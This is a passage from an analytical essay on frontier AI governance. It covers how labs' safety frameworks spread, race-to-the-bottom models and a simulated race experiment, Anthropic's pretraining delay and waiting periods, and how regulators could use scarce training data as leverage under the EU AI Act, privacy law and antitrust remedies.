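Lawmakers can copy a practice that already works at a company, as GovAI notes they have done with company safety frameworks in California, New York and the EU. Once a practice is law, it no longer depends on the lab's success or resolve. Governments can also spread practices through voluntary agreements. In mid-September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. On September 29, Anthropic, Google,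 Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks each company to have an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's example may have helped, though two weeks is probably too short for one essay to have produced an agreement among six companies.

A lab also applies its safety practices to its own users, so the number of people they reach depends directly on its market share. By Sensor Tower's estimates for May 2026, Claude had about 12% of the combined users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. If half of Claude's users left for an assistant that flatters people, Anthropic's work against flattery would protect about 120 million fewer people. Market share matters less for deliberate misuse, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try another model. A safeguard against biological weapons, for example, works well only if every capable model has it.

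Amodei thinks the leading company can do more to improve other companies' safety practices, but adds in a footnote that a lab can still do so to some extent without the lead. That seems right, because only one of the five routes by which safety practices spread, the lab's own users, shrinks in proportion to its market share. The other four depend on rivals, recruits and legislators taking the lab seriously, and nobody has measured how far behind it can fall before they stop doing so.

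### What happened to the safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best test of how a lab's market position affects the spread of its practices, because the first one came from a lab that was not in the lead. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it was a much smaller business than OpenAI. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and Meta did so in February 2025.

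Anthropic's example probably influenced the safety frameworks other companies adopted later, since they share its basic design of testing for dangerous capabilities and tying safeguards to the results. It is hard to tell how much from the order of events alone, because governments organised the Seoul summit and wanted safety promises from companies, and some companies may have hoped to avoid stricter rules.

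Labs have since weakened some of these commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. It may have followed OpenAI's example, or both companies may have responded to the same pressure.

Anthropic's stronger market position did not protect the pledge, which it made as a small company and dropped after becoming one of the strongest competitors in the market. How much a commitment burdens a lab seems to explain better whether it lasted. Both companies still test for dangerous capabilities and publish their safeguards, which takes staff and some time. Neither still promises unconditionally to stop while its rivals carry on, a step that could lose a lab its place at the frontier.

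### Why a lead makes caution affordable

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

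Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins and succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ, the winner's safety is

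*s* = Δ / *e*

with a maximum of 1. The formula follows from the second team's choice. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which then becomes its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It gains nothing by overtaking if *s* − Δ is no larger than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader can raise its safety to Δ/*e* without losing the race.

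Suppose full precautions would delay a lab by five months, and *e* is 0.8. A leader three months ahead has a Δ of 3/5, or 0.6. Its safety is 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. A leader one month ahead has a Δ of 0.2 and a safety of 0.25, so the risk is 75%. If *e* were 0.4, the three-month leader could take full precautions and the one-month leader would face a 50% risk.

Labs could lower *e* by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by every competitor to donate part of any enormous profits, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. Suppose every lab pledges half the prize to causes it minds funding half as much as it minds funding a rival. The effective enmity then falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the one-month leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

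Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens if the leader refuses to cut corners, but the result follows from their assumptions. Suppose a lab with a one-month lead keeps its safety level at 0.8. Its only rival can win with a safety level just under 0.6, so the cautious lab loses, but the risk of disaster falls from 75% to about 40%. If a third lab is level with the second, those two undercut each other until neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. One lab's refusal to cut corners therefore helps against a single rival but can backfire when several labs are close together, as the leading American labs usually are.

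The model has a single finish line and a single possible disaster, while real labs sell products throughout the race and can learn from smaller accidents. It also assumes that every team judges the danger correctly. A lab that underestimates the danger might use a wide lead to earn more money instead of improving safety.

### What a data shortage would do to the race

A data shortage could change the size of the lead or how long precautions take. The table starts from a lab with a two-month lead, again with *e* at 0.8.

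| Effect of the data shortage | Leader's lead | Delay from full precautions | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 5 months | 0.50 | 50% |
| Exclusive data widens the lead | 4 months | 5 months | 1.00 | 0% |
| Data that everyone can buy narrows the lead | 2 weeks | 5 months | about 0.13 | about 87% |
| Training has to wait for data anyway | 2 months | 4 months | 0.63 | 37% |
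| Early release brings in scarce data | 2 months | 8 months | 0.31 | 69% |

A data shortage could widen a lab's lead if that lead is based on users' sessions or an exclusive deal with a bank. The shortage is more likely to narrow the gaps between labs if they mostly buy from the same vendors or distil the same models.

Precautions set a lab back less if it is waiting for experts to finish a dataset, because it can test its current model in the meantime. In *Safety vs. Performance*, a strict standard is also less of a disadvantage while data is short. But precautions set a lab back more if the missing data comes from people using its newest model, because testing before release delays that data.

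The formula assumes that the leader will use its lead for safety. If OpenAI or Google gained the wider lead because it had more users, Anthropic would have to rely on its influence over the leader.

Copying can also reduce the reason to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so the labs slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Armstrong and colleagues find that narrow leads are dangerous because a lab can still win the race by giving up a little safety. Distillation is closer to their case because it leaves the leader with a profitable lead of a few months.

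A shortage might also help safety practices spread by slowing everyone down. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Unsafe work was 1.5 times as fast but carried a risk of losing everything. When a huge prize was close, unsafe developers took over unless that risk exceeded about 78%, even though safe development was better for the group once it exceeded 33%. When the prize was very far away, safe developers could do better, because steady income counted for more than arriving first. But the race would have to be many times longer for that to happen, and Forethought would be surprised if data limits even doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

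### An experiment with a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in a race between two companies developing a technology. Each participant played one of the companies. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A player who won or tied could also have a setback and lose everything. The chance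 of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players could earn far more if both were cautious than if both took risks. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect 6.8. Participants still often chose Unsafe, even in that group.

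The study did not confirm its preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about as often with a 90% maximum as with 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. A group with a 10% maximum, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups.

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored other patterns in the data and found that the strongest was players' response to their opponent's last choice. In one regression, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it next.

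The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out the player's first choice (*p* = 0.113). In the regression, players who had just chosen Unsafe were instead somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

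The participants were also online volunteers playing for small stakes, not companies with boards, lawyers and reputations. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave with less competition. Because earlier choices influenced later ones, the regressions cannot prove that an opponent's move caused the response.

The setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Tan (2026) argues in the theoretical draft *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this shared harm would give racers even less reason to hold back. If a disaster harms the winner and the loser equally, its size cancels out when each compares racing with waiting.

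The experiment supports a modest version of premise 4, in which a lab that visibly relaxes its standards may lead others to do the same. The revisions of the safety frameworks fit that pattern. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a lab would become careless merely because a data shortage left it behind.

### Anthropic's training delay in November 2026

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run tests whether a leading lab can restrain itself. In a passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

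The delay will probably do little to slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its other research and can use what it learns in the meantime.

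Amodei also announced an experiment that may matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait applies to every new model, so its effects add up. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

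| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |

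All these estimates come from versions of one model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They also assume that developers maintain the waiting periods throughout the acceleration, which Anthropic has not promised to do.

The pretraining delay is useful even though its effect on the industry is only two or three days, because it gives Anthropic time for safety work and gives rivals an example. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but agreeing with an essay is much easier than postponing a model. By early December, rivals had had less than a week to respond to the delay itself.

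### Whether a safety-focused lab speeds up the race

Amodei argues for a "Race to the Top" on the grounds that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so a careful company can reduce them by developing better safety methods, giving the public better information about risks, and setting an example. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

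Critics think Anthropic contributes to the race it wants to slow. Karpf points out that the company calling for a slowdown is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic pushes others to race, and Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

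Gan's model estimates how adding a lab changes the race, which helps in weighing the two views. Each lab divides its computing power among research on better models, safety research and serving customers. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but increases the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every lab.

| Situation | Length of the race from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts | Risk of catastrophe |
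|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, one of which almost stops its research | not given | 57% |
| Three labs under a common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, adding a third lab raises the risk from 53% to 75%, which supports the critics. A safety-focused third lab could roughly offset this by persuading the other two to join it in spending 25% of their computing power on safety research instead of 5%. The risk would then fall to 54%, even though all three labs would also race faster. The spread of published frameworks is far from enough to meet this demanding standard.

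Gan calls these numbers illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and starting from 25% instead makes the differences much smaller. The model also assumes that all labs are equally careful and that adding a lab does not by itself add danger if every lab works at the same pace. The results would be more favourable to Anthropic if it had displaced a careless competitor instead of joining the existing labs.

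One lab's restraint achieves only about 27% of what a common limit would, because its rivals slow down only partly. This supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic cannot solve the problem alone, but it also shows that one lab's restraint can help. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risk very small.

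The two sides agree that industry-wide rules would do more than one company's example. They disagree about what a careful lab should do until those rules exist, which depends on how rivals would behave without that lab. Nobody can observe that directly, but open models quickly caught up with Claude Opus 4.5, and MiniMax rushed to distil a new Claude model, which suggests that followers move faster when Anthropic moves ahead. A data shortage would make this worse, because a better Claude would be a better source of scarce training data for labs with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's defences against distillation therefore affect how much its progress speeds up the rest of the field.

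## What regulators could use as leverage if data were scarce

Industry-wide rules work only if governments can see what developers are doing and stop those who break them. Governments have mostly relied on chips for this. Premise 5 is that governments' leverage over developers would change if data replaced compute as the scarce input.

### Why governments started with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than AI's other inputs because regulators can detect it, withhold it and count it, and because few firms supply it. Regulators can detect a frontier training run because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip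 can cut off its user. Every chip has a known speed, so regulators can add up a company's total computing power. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML sells.

These properties let a government find out who could train a powerful model, steer chips towards some developers and away from others, and enforce a ban. Data and algorithms are much harder to control. Once someone publishes a dataset, anyone can copy it almost for free, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

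Sastry and colleagues rated compute and data on how easy each is to detect, withhold and count, and on how concentrated its supply is. They rated compute high on all four tests, and data medium on withholding and counting but low on detection and concentration of supply.

### How four kinds of data do on the same tests

A single rating for data hides large differences between kinds of data. The first two rows of the table are Sastry and colleagues' ratings. The others are rough judgements based on how labs obtain each kind.

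| Input | Can regulators detect it? | Can they withhold it? | Can they count it? | Do few firms supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data as a whole | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Public text | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| User data | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Expert work | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Synthetic data | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

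Public text would give regulators the least leverage. At four bytes a token, the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives. Those drives would be much harder to find than a data centre. Anyone can also download Common Crawl, so a ban on using public text would mostly bind developers who obey the law.

User data would give regulators the most leverage. A handful of companies hold most of it, regulators know who they are, and a court can order them to stop using it. Compliance would be hard to check, though, because outsiders cannot see whether a lab trained on a particular set of chats. Regulators would have similar leverage over hospitals and banks, which hold many of the records that labs lack and already answer to regulators.

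Expert work creates records of contracts and payments, so a government could require vendors such as Mercor or Surge to report what they sell and to whom. It could not easily cut off a lab, because the lab could hire the same doctors or mathematicians directly or turn to one of dozens of small vendors. Regulators could count the hours and the money, but an hour from a leading mathematician may be worth far more than an hour from a student.

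A lab can make synthetic data in its own data centre, which leaves regulators no supplier to question. But it needs chips and a strong model, and a lab without such a model has to get answers from someone else's. Regulators could therefore control synthetic data mostly by controlling compute and access to the best models. A shortage of human-made text would make chips more useful to regulators as leverage over synthetic data.

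The best evidence for a data shortage is of gaps in what existing data covers, and private institutions hold many of the records that would fill those gaps. Regulators would therefore have the most leverage over some of the data that labs want most, but only when the institutions holding it are within their borders.

### Rules tied to the size of a training run

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why such thresholds suited the years when progress came from larger pretraining runs. Compute roughly predicted how capable a model would be, and only a few rich companies could afford enough of it, so regulators could concentrate on those companies and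 leave everyone else alone.

Caputo argues that this stops working if companies can improve models without larger pretraining runs, through reinforcement learning, better data or longer reasoning. More companies could then reach the limit of what pretraining offers and compete to get past it, so regulators would have more developers to watch and less idea of where to expect the next advance. Export controls would also matter less if chips stopped being the main obstacle.

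OpenAI's record fits part of this argument, since its gains over 18 months came from stages after pretraining. But the EU rule is less exposed than Caputo suggests. It counts the cumulative compute used for training, which under recital 111 of the Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. The European Commission can also classify a model as risky based on its capabilities. Caputo would reply that the Commission needs some way to decide which models to examine, and in practice that is likely to be the compute threshold.

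Compute used after release is the clearer gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU threshold is in force, the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations ended when the government revoked the order behind it, and the UK's approach is not yet law. None of them covers inference, the compute a model uses when it answers. In Ansari's example, a capability takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts and reasons for longer. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for deciding which models to look at first.

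Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give another reason to expect chips to lose influence. They compare a leading lab, whose budget grows about 3.6-fold each year, with a developer that always spends $1,000. For both, better hardware and algorithms increase the effective compute each dollar buys about 3.9-fold each year. In their model, prediction error falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor is proportional to *C*^−0.155, where *C* is effective compute, so each further increase in compute helps less. Their formula implies that the leader's advantage peaks a little over three years after the two start level and then shrinks.

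This result assumes that both developers train on the same kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds when models learn from reinforcement learning or synthetic data. If the leader has exclusive data, its models could learn things its rival's could not, so its advantage need not shrink. Data shortages could therefore weaken chip controls against rivals who can get the same data, while leaving the leader ahead of those who cannot.

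Chips are still not easy to get. Caputo thought demand for them might fall if pretraining stalled, but OpenAI's compute bill roughly tripled in 2026. Even if a data shortage limits some kinds of progress, cutting off a lab's chip supply would still hurt it badly.

### Whether a data threshold could replace a compute threshold

Caputo suggests that data could trigger legal duties, as compute does now. A developer might have to report any model trained on more than a given amount of data, or on sensitive data.

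A threshold based on the amount of training data would add little to the present one, which is based on computation. By the formula Villalobos and colleagues used, about 6 trillion tokens is the best amount of data for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so a 6-trillion-token rule would cover much the same models. It would also miss some of the most valuable data. Microsoft made an improved reasoning version of Phi-4 by training it further on about 8.3 billion tokens of answers from a stronger model, roughly 0.14% of 6 trillion.

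A threshold based on content makes more sense. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that small models can match much larger ones when they learn from the right data. In one example, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a test of outlining objects in images, while a general model with 3 billion parameters scored 73.4. The example shows that size is a poor guide to ability on a narrow task. It isn't evidence about broad ability, but the danger might also come from a narrow ability, such as designing a pathogen.

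Caputo therefore proposes stricter tests for models whose developers chose data that makes them specialise in biological research. He also suggests that a government or private body could hold the most sensitive data and admit only vetted researchers, as already happens with some nuclear and biological work. Restricting access in this way seems the most promising use of data as leverage, because it covers a small amount of material that few people need, but it works only for data that nobody has published.

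### Five proposals for regulating training data

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) offers the most detailed plan. It proposes controlling what models learn to prevent dangerous abilities, as a supplement to chip controls and tests of finished models.

One proposal starts with a marker called a canary token. Someone who publishes dangerous information would put a unique random string in the document and register it with a regulator, which would privately tell developers. Developers would then have to search their training data and remove any document containing the string. This is cheap and builds on tools that security teams already use. But the marker works only if the string is copied exactly. If a lab has a model rewrite web pages before training, as Microsoft did for Phi-4, the string may disappear while the information remains. A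 developer who wants the dangerous material could also use the markers to find it.

The second proposal would require developers to filter harmful content out of their datasets. Government agencies would set the criteria and auditors would check the filters. Filtering could remove knowledge that later safeguards can't reliably hide, but developers and regulators would have to agree on what is harmful. Hausenloy and colleagues note that a model may need to see racist text to recognise racism. The stronger objection, from Gupta and colleagues, is that models now take in documents while they work, so a capable model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous method could learn it from a paper in the prompt.

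Hausenloy and colleagues would also require large developers and data vendors to report their pretraining and post-training datasets to an outside evaluator. Such reports would show regulators what labs are trying to teach their models, but the datasets are too large for people to check. A dataset the size of Llama 3's would hold about 9 billion average web pages. If 90 of those pages were dangerous, an auditor who read a random million would have about a 1% chance of seeing one. Software could scan every page, but the regulator would need the full dataset, the staff to run the scan and some proof that the developer had left nothing out. Labs would also resist because the data they order shows where their models are weak, and several left Scale AI to keep Meta from learning about those weaknesses.

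Another proposal is to make developers protect their datasets as carefully as their models' weights, with encryption, access controls and audits. Labs already have a commercial reason to do this, since a competitor could use stolen data to build a similar model. A hostile government could also use it to build a dangerous one. But security doesn't prevent misuse by the lab itself, and it strengthens whoever already has the best data. Users can also extract some training data from a finished model by prompting it, and Hausenloy and colleagues know of few, if any, established defences against that.

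Regulators could require data vendors to verify the identity of customers who buy large or sensitive datasets, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Governments could then notice an unknown buyer assembling a dataset on pathogens. The rule would miss labs that hire experts directly or build RL environments from public code. Buyers could also split their orders or use front companies. Some developers already go to great lengths to hide who they are. Anthropic, for example, reported that 24,000 fraudulent accounts were used to distil Claude.

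Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce the markers first, then reporting and identity checks, and finally filtering and dataset security if the earlier steps were not enough. They concede that synthetic data threatens the whole plan. A model outside the rules could generate the dangerous text that filters removed elsewhere, and a developer could produce such text without involving any vendor. Training methods that need less data would also make a small, hidden dataset more dangerous.

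Controlling scarce data is much better suited to addressing specific dangers than to slowing AI progress overall. Hausenloy and colleagues hope it could also prevent uncontrolled scaling, but they assume that data needs grow in proportion to compute. Under Villalobos and colleagues' formula, data needs grow only with the square root of compute, and a lab could generate some of the extra text itself.

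### What the EU AI Act requires on data

The AI Act already contains a weaker version of the reporting proposal. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

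The summary describes sources in general terms, so it mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. A regulator could learn from it that a lab trained on user chats or synthetic data, but not what that data contained. The Commission has much more leverage from its power to demand more information than from the summary.

The burden on developers is mostly paperwork. The disclosure duty takes no data away from anyone, so early collectors keep their advantage, which may be large. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) describes platforms such as X closing their data to outside developers to keep it for themselves or sell it. A lab that copied those sites while they were open has material that a newcomer would now have to pay for.

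### Whether privacy rules protect the companies that already have data

Data protection law gives European regulators strong leverage over user data, because a company needs a legal basis to use personal information. Ireland's court case over X's European posts shows that a regulator can prevent a company from using data it has already collected. Removing the data's influence from a finished model is far harder. Courts and settlements have mostly let companies keep their models. Anthropic, for example, agreed to destroy its pirated books but kept its models.

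Privacy rules can also hurt the wrong companies. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, note that a rule that reduces the data each customer supplies slows everyone's learning. This has little effect on a leader that has already learned most of what it needs, but it hurts a follower that depends on new customers to catch up.

For example, suppose the value of user data follows the curve 10*N* / (*N* + 1), where *N* is millions of user-years collected. The leader has 300 million user-years and gains 100 million more this year. A newcomer has a million users and no earlier data.

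| | Leader's value | Newcomer's value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new privacy rule | 9.98 | 5.00 | 4.98 |
| Rule halves the data from each user | 9.97 | 3.33 | 6.64 |

Under the rule, the leader loses less than a hundredth of a point and the newcomer loses 1.67 points. The effect would be smaller if old chats lost their value quickly, which they probably do for agents.

By this argument, a strict new limit on training on chats would favour OpenAI and Google over Anthropic, which has fewer users and began using consumer chats by default only in 2025. It would hurt Safe Superintelligence even more if that company ever launched a product. People may still want the limit to protect their privacy. Hagiu and Wright add that rules aimed only at incumbents could help newcomers, so the effect on competition depends on how a rule is designed. A limit on how long companies may keep old conversations,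 for instance, would take more data from the leader.

### When regulators force companies to share

Competition law can do the opposite and make a leader hand over its data. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly, ordered it to share parts of its search index and some user-interaction data with qualified competitors. Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google asked the appeals court in October to throw out the monopoly finding itself. The Justice Department and Google have asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google also complains that enforcers want measures that go beyond the judge's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust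 Fixes*.

The EU has gone further by naming AI companies as possible recipients. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reports that binding rules announced in July require Google to share anonymised search data with eligible rival search engines and with AI chatbots that search the web. The rules apply the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large online platforms. Google appealed in September, and *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes its objection that the decision would expose private searches "without sufficient anonymization".

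Google has an obvious commercial interest in that objection, but the problem is real. Common searches reveal little about anyone, and rivals already see plenty of them. Rare searches are more likely to identify a person, and small rivals have no data on them. Stronger anonymisation may therefore make the shared data less useful to those rivals.

The remedy is unusual among the existing powers because it reduces the advantage of having collected data early and puts most of the burden on Google and its users. But Hagiu and Wright warn that forced sharing can weaken competition for customers. A newcomer that might have offered a free year of service to win a million users and learn from them has less reason to do so if it expects to receive the leader's data anyway. Customers lose the discount now and gain from stronger rivals later, so the overall effect on them could be good or bad.

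Radsch argues that such remedies are too narrow because competition authorities look at one market at a time, while companies combine data from many products. She reports that Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 products and that people upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. A search remedy leaves all of that data with Google and leaves ChatGPT's conversations with OpenAI. Hagiu and Wright, who think policymakers often overstate the power of data, would worry mainly where people find it hard to switch products. That may become true of chatbots that remember years of a user's work.

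Forced sharing can conflict with safety, because data that has gone to ten companies is much harder to withhold from an eleventh, and some recipients may have weak safeguards. But a regulator that decides who is eligible could require recipients to protect the data and test their models in return for access, which would give careful labs a small advantage. The reports on the Google cases mention no condition about AI safety.

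### When a government collects the data itself

A government can also organise the production of data that no market supplies, and Depue fears China will do this. Stan reports that in June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028, covering fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and robotics. The labs lack data in many of these fields. American labs have to persuade banks and utilities one at a time to share their data, and several have refused.

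The plan is part of a longer effort. In *Nigel Cory Testimony*, Cory (2026) describes China's data governance to a US commission as a sustained, state-directed strategy. *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy* (Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, 2025) reports that China was the first country to create official markets for data and that it lets companies list data as an asset on their balance sheets.

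A shift away from chips would also help China. Caputo notes that it would blunt American export controls, and that China's registry of algorithms, created in 2021, has given its officials practice in tracking many systems. They might therefore find a crowded frontier easier to supervise than Western regulators would.

There are good reasons to doubt that the plan will work. WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers, so the government has not yet solved data hoarding at home. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that censorship and rivalry between bureaucracies reduce the quality of Chinese data and make it harder to share. It adds that generating and processing more data takes compute, which favours the United States. The University of Virginia's *China’s AI/ML Data Environment* (2025) also questions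 how seriously analysts should take Beijing's sweeping announcements. Even if officials order a hospital to hand over its files, they cannot easily ensure that the files are accurate or show how a good doctor reasons.

The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub warns that the United States is starting to copy China's centralised approach, which weakens privacy, security and democratic accountability. A public dataset could avoid some of those risks. A government could pay volunteers to record their work and let any lab use the results if it met published safety standards. This would give the government leverage over developers beyond what chip controls provide, but only while labs could not get equally good data elsewhere.
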